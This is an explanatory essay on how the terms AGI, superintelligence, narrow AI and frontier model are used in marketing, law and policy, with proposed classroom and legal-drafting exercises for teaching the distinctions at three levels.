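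There is plenty of evidence that the term "AGI" helps sell things. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion and was explicitly meant to pay for AGI research. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, people who warn that AI could destroy humanity also help sustain the image of an all-powerful machine.

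The usual reply is that these words already have legal and financial effects, so refusing to define them lets somebody else decide what they mean. That is clearly true of "frontier model", which determines what companies must do under California law, and of "superintelligence" in the Sanders–Casar bill. It is less true of "AGI" than it was a year ago, because the best-known contract to rely on the word now relies on it much less. Aguilera Briones reports that Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depend on technological milestones. The public documents don't explain the change.

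A better reply is that Hanna and Bender's own complaint is about vagueness. A company can promise anything with a word that has no fixed meaning, but an exact definition gives critics something to test. OpenAI's charter is the best example, because critics can use it to dispute the company's claims about Astra. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that the public can hold AI companies to account for the goals they announce, even if those goals turn out to be impossible. It also notes that people argue about what "the environment" includes without concluding that environmental policy is meaningless.

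Their objection still applies when the seller writes the definition. The $100 billion test was exact, but it measured profits rather than intelligence. Even when a term is defined, it therefore still makes sense to follow Hanna and Bender's advice and ask which social problems the speaker is trying to cover up.

### Three remedies for one muddled sentence

People who are unhappy with the current terms can keep them and state a definition each time, replace them, or name the specific ability they care about. The differences are easiest to see with an example. Suppose a draft law says:

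"Companies must obtain government approval before they release AGI or any other frontier superintelligence."

This wording treats AGI as a kind of superintelligence, and superintelligence as something companies might release next month. A company with a good new chatbot couldn't tell whether it needed approval. Each of the invented rewrites below uses one remedy.

| Remedy | Companies must obtain government approval before they release… |
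|---|---|
| Keep the term and define it | "…an AGI, meaning a single AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks on the agency's published list as well as the median adult." |
| Replace the term | "…transformative AI." |
| Name the ability and a threshold | "…an AI system that, without human help, breaks into at least three of the ten protected networks in the agency's test." |

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists six requirements for a good legal definition. The definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible.

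The first rewrite is precise, and the agency can update its list. But the rewrite would require approval for a harmless, versatile office assistant and not for a specialised program that designed nerve agents. The problem arose because the drafters chose a term for breadth when they were worried about danger, not because they defined it. Defining the term lets them discover this before the law passes.

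The second rewrite is the worst. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and a company can't know before a release whether its product will do that. The change might also come from many products together, with no single release to approve.

Other replacements have different faults. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "powerful AI" because he thinks AGI is overhyped, according to Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, but the phrase doesn't specify how powerful. "General-purpose AI" is a good choice for someone who means only breadth, but its legal definition in the EU would probably cover small chatbots that run on a laptop. A new term can also become a brand. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that labels such as Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence" make the debate over terms partly a matter of one company's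 product plans.

The third rewrite is the best law. A company can test its system before release, and nobody has to decide whether a hacking program is intelligent. Its main weakness is that it covers only one danger, so legislators would need a separate clause for each of the others. Exact wording can also leave a loophole. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send them through space without putting them in orbit, strictly speaking. A company might likewise build a system that broke into two networks in the test and many more outside it.

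Specific wording is useful outside the law too. Toner suggests that people who expect AI to change the world suddenly should name the development that would cause it, such as AI that does all AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Such predictions are easier to prove wrong, according to the reply on LessWrong. They are also easier to picture. Toner quotes Ajeya Cotra's complaint that phrases like "cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over.

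The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold anyone can act on, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over a long period (as summarised by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Someone who accepts this should name the effect as well as the ability, for example the share of hospitals that use AI to read X-rays.

Sometimes, however, a term is hard to replace with a list of abilities. A journalist who reports that OpenAI expects to reach AGI can't replace "AGI" with abilities the company never mentioned. The best option is to keep the word and give the company's definition, or say that there isn't one. "Superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense is also hard to replace, because a list of everything such a machine could do better than people would never end.

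## Teaching the terms at three levels

A course can teach people to ask for a definition whenever they hear "AGI", whereas a speaker who defines the term helps only the audience of that talk. The best-known frameworks for teaching AI in schools give little help with this because they barely cover the four terms.

### What existing frameworks teach

The OECD and the European Commission launched the final version of their AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools on 18 June 2026. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries gave feedback on the draft. The framework will contribute to PISA 2029, the OECD's international study of 15-year-olds, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time.

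The AILit Framework has 19 competences, each with expectations at a basic, intermediate and advanced level. Pupils learn, for example, to check a chatbot's answers and to explain how biased data can lead to unfair results. None of the 19 mentions narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence or frontier models. The closest is a statement that there are "many types of AI systems", which work differently depending on their purpose, programming and training data. The framework's German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026), describes two types: generative AI, which creates new content, and predictive AI, which includes spam filters and recommendation systems.

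Those types describe a system's output, so a basic chatbot and a superintelligence that wrote excellent novels would both be generative AI. A pupil could master all 19 competences without learning what Senator Sanders wants to ban.

Two older frameworks that influenced this one have a similar emphasis. AI4K12, an American initiative, organises the subject around five "big ideas": perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. UNESCO's 2024 framework for students covers a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and system design. These headings are about how AI works and how people should use it, not how general or capable a system is. At university level, the terminology row of Clemson University's *AI Literacy Framework* (2025) gives examples of basic terms, including "machine learning", "large language model" and "training data", but none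 of the four discussed here.

Pupils hear these terms whether or not schools teach them, though there is a reasonable case for leaving them out. Experts still can't agree on what AGI is, and the OECD and European Commission wanted to teach knowledge that would stay relevant as AI changed. But their draft framework, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025), cites a survey of 5,218 young people in which 55% had learned about AI from social media, 35% from the news and only 15% from educators.

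The terms are more common in writing about AI risk. Keep the Future Human has a table of seven kinds of AI, from narrow AI to superintelligence, with no row for frontier models. It divides AGI into weak, partial and full versions, and full AGI has to match or beat top experts at essentially every mental task. A student who learned only the definition of full AGI would be confused by Genewein and colleagues, who require median human performance on most tasks.

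### What learners get wrong

Some of the best evidence of confusion comes from people who buy and use AI. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an American emergency centre that had begun using machine translation for texts to 911. The service was advertised as supporting 55 languages. In September 2025 an Arabic speaker and a Nepali speaker tried it, and both had problems. The service was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters.

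Court and colleagues list misconceptions they have repeatedly met among the public, including the beliefs that "AI" is a well-defined term and that AI has superhuman intelligence. They did not measure how common these beliefs are, but their example of a translation service is useful for teaching the difference between breadth and level of performance. The number of languages is the service's breadth, and the quality of each translation is its level of performance. A buyer who asked only about the number of languages would think the service was excellent, whatever the quality of its translations.

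The AIMS survey comes closest to measuring how people understand the four terms. In it, American adults expected AGI to arrive three years before human-level AI. The survey didn't cover their reasons, and it included no schoolchildren.

Comparing examples is a promising way to teach these distinctions. In 2013 the psychologist Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments and found that learners who compared cases generally learned more than those who studied cases separately or in other ways. Those experiments covered other subjects, and no well-known study has tested lessons on the four AI terms, so the exercises below are proposals that teachers will probably need to adjust.

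### Introductory tier: pupils and the general public

Beginners need one sentence for each term:

- Narrow AI does one job, or a few closely related jobs, however well it does them.
- AGI is AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person, though experts disagree about the exact test.
- Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at almost everything, and nobody has built it yet.
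- A frontier model is one of the best general-purpose AI models at the moment, though some laws have their own definition.

The AILit Framework suggests a game called "AI or Not", in which young pupils decide whether everyday devices and apps use AI. A sorting exercise could follow it.

In this exercise, students draw a grid with two columns, "one job" and "many kinds of job", and three rows for how well a system performs. They then place five cards on it: a chess engine, a program that reads handwritten postcodes, a spam filter that misses half the spam, a small chatbot on an old laptop, and an imaginary superintelligence.

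| | One job | Many kinds of job |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every person | Chess engine | Imaginary superintelligence |
| About as good as most people | Postcode reader | |
| Worse than most people | Spam filter | Small chatbot |

Some pupils will probably put the small chatbot under "one job" because it isn't very good, mistaking "narrow" for "weak". The teacher can ask what the chatbot will at least attempt, such as a poem, a recipe or a sum, and then ask the same about the chess engine.

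The teacher then hands out a card for the best chatbot on sale. The card belongs in the right-hand column, but no single row fits, because the chatbot does some things better than almost anyone and others badly. Pupils can stretch a piece of string down the column to show this range. This introduces the idea of a jagged profile without using the term.

Finally, the teacher puts a sticker marked "frontier" on the best chatbot's card and announces that another company has released a better one. Pupils should move the sticker to the new chatbot's card and leave the old card where it is. A pupil who also moves the old card down thinks the old chatbot has become less capable.

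### Simplifications that last

The grid has only two columns, although breadth comes in degrees, and "most people" is vague. A later course can correct these faults by dividing the columns, replacing the rows with percentiles and specifying which people to compare the system with, while keeping every card in roughly the same place.

A chatbot that does many things badly doesn't fit anywhere on the ladder from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. A later teacher can't fix this by adding detail and has to tell the student that the order was wrong.

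Before using a simplification, a teacher can ask whether a more advanced course would add to it or have to correct it. "AGI is roughly human-level AI" is acceptable because a later course only has to explain which humans and which tasks, but a later course would have to correct "Narrow AI develops into AGI."

Popular explainers often fail this test too. Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026), a guide for news readers, describes ChatGPT and Claude as capable with "specific sets of tasks" and contrasts them with AGI, which would work across different areas. Readers could easily conclude that chatbots are narrow AI. An equally short description would be that chatbots attempt many kinds of task, do some of them badly, and meet some definitions of AGI but not others.

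The AILit Framework has a similar problem. One of its knowledge statements is that AI lacks "critical thinking, context and originality", although it can simulate them. Pupils may take this to mean that AI can't produce anything new, and then hear that an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted a famous hypothesis. The statement might still be true if originality requires a conscious mind, but then it is about whether machines have minds, the subject of Searle's Chinese room argument, rather than what AI can do.

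The ladder is harder to defend as a useful simplification than the planetary model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus. Chemistry teachers correct that model years later, which works fairly well for students who continue with chemistry. But most people who take an introductory AI course will never take another, so they will still have the ladder in mind when they vote or read the news. The planetary model is also much easier to teach than the accurate one, whereas the grid is about as easy to teach as the ladder.

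### Intermediate tier: students, journalists and officials

Learners at this level have to deal with other people's claims. They need to know the main rival definitions of AGI, and that "frontier model" can refer to a model's rank or a legal category. Above all, they need to get used to asking which definition a claim relies on.

That question works best when it is specific. A journalist can ask a company which tasks its system does, which people it compared the system with, and what result would make it withdraw the claim. If the company can't answer, that is worth reporting.

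Statements by two chief executives make a good discussion example, because the two men may expect similar machines and disagree mainly about the word "AGI". Zeteo reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects his company to reach AGI by the end of 2026, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called AGI a "marketing term". But Amodei has also said that AI systems better than humans at most things are close.

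**Exercise.** An invented company, Northlight, says its new model is a frontier model and an AGI. A California official says the model is not a frontier model under state law. Who is right, given these facts?

- The model beats every other model on most general tests.
- Training it took 6 × 10^25 operations.
- It does 550 tasks on a list of 1,000 mental tasks as well as the median adult.
- It completes 15% of freelance projects at least as well as a professional.

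The company and the official both use "frontier model" correctly. Northlight's model is among the most capable of its time, but its training compute is 60% of California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

Whether the system is an AGI depends on the definition. It passes a test that requires median performance on most tasks, as long as the list of tasks is fair. It almost certainly doesn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, because a system that matches professionals on 15% of projects is unlikely to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

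A model can be an AGI without being a frontier model. Students may be tempted to answer otherwise, but that treats "frontier model" as a stage on the way to AGI and a legal threshold for compute as a measure of ability.

Students should finish by rewriting the headline "Northlight achieves AGI". One accurate version is "Northlight says its AI matches a typical adult on 55% of mental tasks". It is less exciting, but a reader can ask to see the list of tasks.

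Officials and company staff may have a legal reason to take such a course. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff have adequate AI literacy. However, the European think tank interface writes that there is "no published evidence" that any AI literacy programme achieves what the article requires. Course organisers could at least test their own by giving participants an exercise like this one before the course and a similar one a few months later, to see whether the habit of asking for definitions has lasted.

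### Specialist tier: researchers and drafters of law

Specialists have to write definitions that other people will apply, sometimes with money or a criminal penalty at stake. They need to understand graded scales, ways of combining scores, and thresholds. The AILit Framework offers a foundation for this, since pupils at its advanced level design their own criteria for evaluating an AI system. Specialists also have to consider how a company might respond to the criteria they write.

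**Exercise.** An invented law will require the developer of any "broadly capable system" to publish safety tests. Officials plan to score each system from 0 to 100 in ten areas of work, such as accounting, planning and chemistry. Choose a rule for deciding which systems the law covers, and test it on these four cases:

- The *all-rounder* scores 80 in every area.
- The *trimmed system* once scored 90 in every area. Its developer has switched off its planning features, so it now scores 0 in planning and 90 in the other nine.
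- The *twin products* each score 90 in five areas and 0 in the other five. The developer sells them together, and between them they cover all ten.
- The *chemist* scores 100 in chemistry and 10 in everything else.

The table shows the result under three possible rules.

| System | Average of at least 80 | Geometric mean of at least 80 | At least 80 in six or more areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-rounder | Covered (80) | Covered (80) | Covered (ten areas) |
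| Trimmed system | Covered (81) | Not covered (0) | Covered (nine areas) |
| Twin products, tested separately | Not covered (45 each) | Not covered (0 each) | Not covered (five areas each) |
| Chemist | Not covered (19) | Not covered (about 13) | Not covered (one area) |

This exercise should show students why the geometric mean is the wrong answer here. The company doesn't want its system to qualify as general, and under the geometric mean it can avoid the law by switching off one feature, even though the system is just as capable in the other nine areas. The geometric mean looks like the most careful choice because it prevents high scores in some areas from masking a serious weakness in another, but that is an advantage when a company wants to prove that its system is general.

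The same formula can therefore be strict in a contract that rewards AGI and lenient in a law that regulates it. Specialists will miss this if they ask which formula best measures generality without considering the consequences of the result.

Counting areas works better in this case. A developer would have to cripple five of the all-rounder's ten areas to escape, which would ruin the product. But the rule still needs an extra sentence for the twin products. A workable draft is:

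"A broadly capable system is an AI system that scores at least 80 in six or more of the ten areas when officials test it with all the software its developer supplies. Products that a developer sells for use together count as one system."

The twin products now count as one system that scores 90 in all ten areas. The definition still rightly excludes the chemistry system, which isn't broadly capable. Legislators who worry about chemical weapons need a separate clause, because stretching "broadly capable" to include the chemistry system would also cover many harmless specialist tools.

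The draft still does not cover a system that scores 79 in every area, or a pair of products from different companies that customers combine themselves. Customers may also be able to switch disabled features back on, so the officials should test any version that a customer could easily restore. In a good answer, the drafter lists such cases and states which ones they have decided to accept.

### When official or commercial usage conflicts with the lesson

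Teachers in the United States now have to explain a government use of "super intelligence" that conflicts with the technical term. In October 2026 the White House announced the 2027 Presidential Super Intelligence Challenge, a competition for pupils, teachers and schools from kindergarten through high school. *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* (Giella, 2026) explains that teams of pupils use "SI" tools to tackle problems in their communities. Schools can earn the First Lady Seal of SI Readiness if they sign up by 18 December and complete a set of milestones by 30 April 2027.

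The White House launched the competition as the Presidential AI Challenge (*First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge*, 2025). The National Science Foundation (NSF) calls the new one the "second annual Presidential SI Challenge". Only the name changed, but a child who entered both years might think that the technology had changed completely.

Official websites don't always make this clear. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, from the White House, offers "SI literacy and training" to pupils and teachers, and applies the new name to policies from 2025, before the name existed. A pupil looking for the original documents should search for "AI". In October, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, also from the White House, still used both "SI initiatives" and "AI Education" on the same page. According to Giella, even the first lady told an interviewer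 in November that she uses AI for research, and warned people to "not believe everything" it tells them.

Translation makes the confusion worse. Alwihda Info's *États-Unis : Melania Trump lance le Défi présidentiel de la super-intelligence 2027* (2026) spells the name both "super-intelligence" and "superintelligence". The second is also the normal French word for a machine that far surpasses people, so a reader could reasonably think that American schoolchildren were competing to build one.

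A teacher can deal with this without taking a political position. The executive order applies to federal agencies, so it doesn't require schools to change the words they use in lessons. Pupils who enter the competition should use its official name and fill in the forms as the organisers ask. In class, the teacher can add, "When the US government writes 'SI', it means what we call AI."

The teacher can then turn the conflict into an exercise. Suppose a team builds a program that sorts photographs of lost property into coats, bags and bottles. The teacher asks whether it is super intelligence. A good answer is "Yes in the government's sense, because it is AI, and no in the researchers' sense, because it does one small job." Answering only "no" would be incomplete, because it ignores how a government uses the words. In an exam, a pupil who uses the official meaning and says so should get full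 marks.

The same approach works for commercial names. If Meta calls its assistant "personal superintelligence", pupils can record who uses the term, what the company means by it, and where the product belongs on the grid.

### How often to update a course

Definitions change more slowly than the systems they describe. The OECD adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. Examples can go out of date within months. Keep the Future Human's 2025 table uses o1 and Claude 3.5 to illustrate advanced models at about the average human level. Students in a course that still used those examples in December 2026 would badly underestimate current AI.

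It makes sense to check the named models before each new class and the definitions once a year. Legal definitions also need checking whenever a relevant law changes or takes effect, as New York's will in January.

Teachers can reduce this work by choosing examples that last. Chess engines and spam filters will still be narrow AI in ten years. Only the card for the best current chatbot needs regular replacement, and it should be dated so that a student who finds old notes knows when the claim was true.
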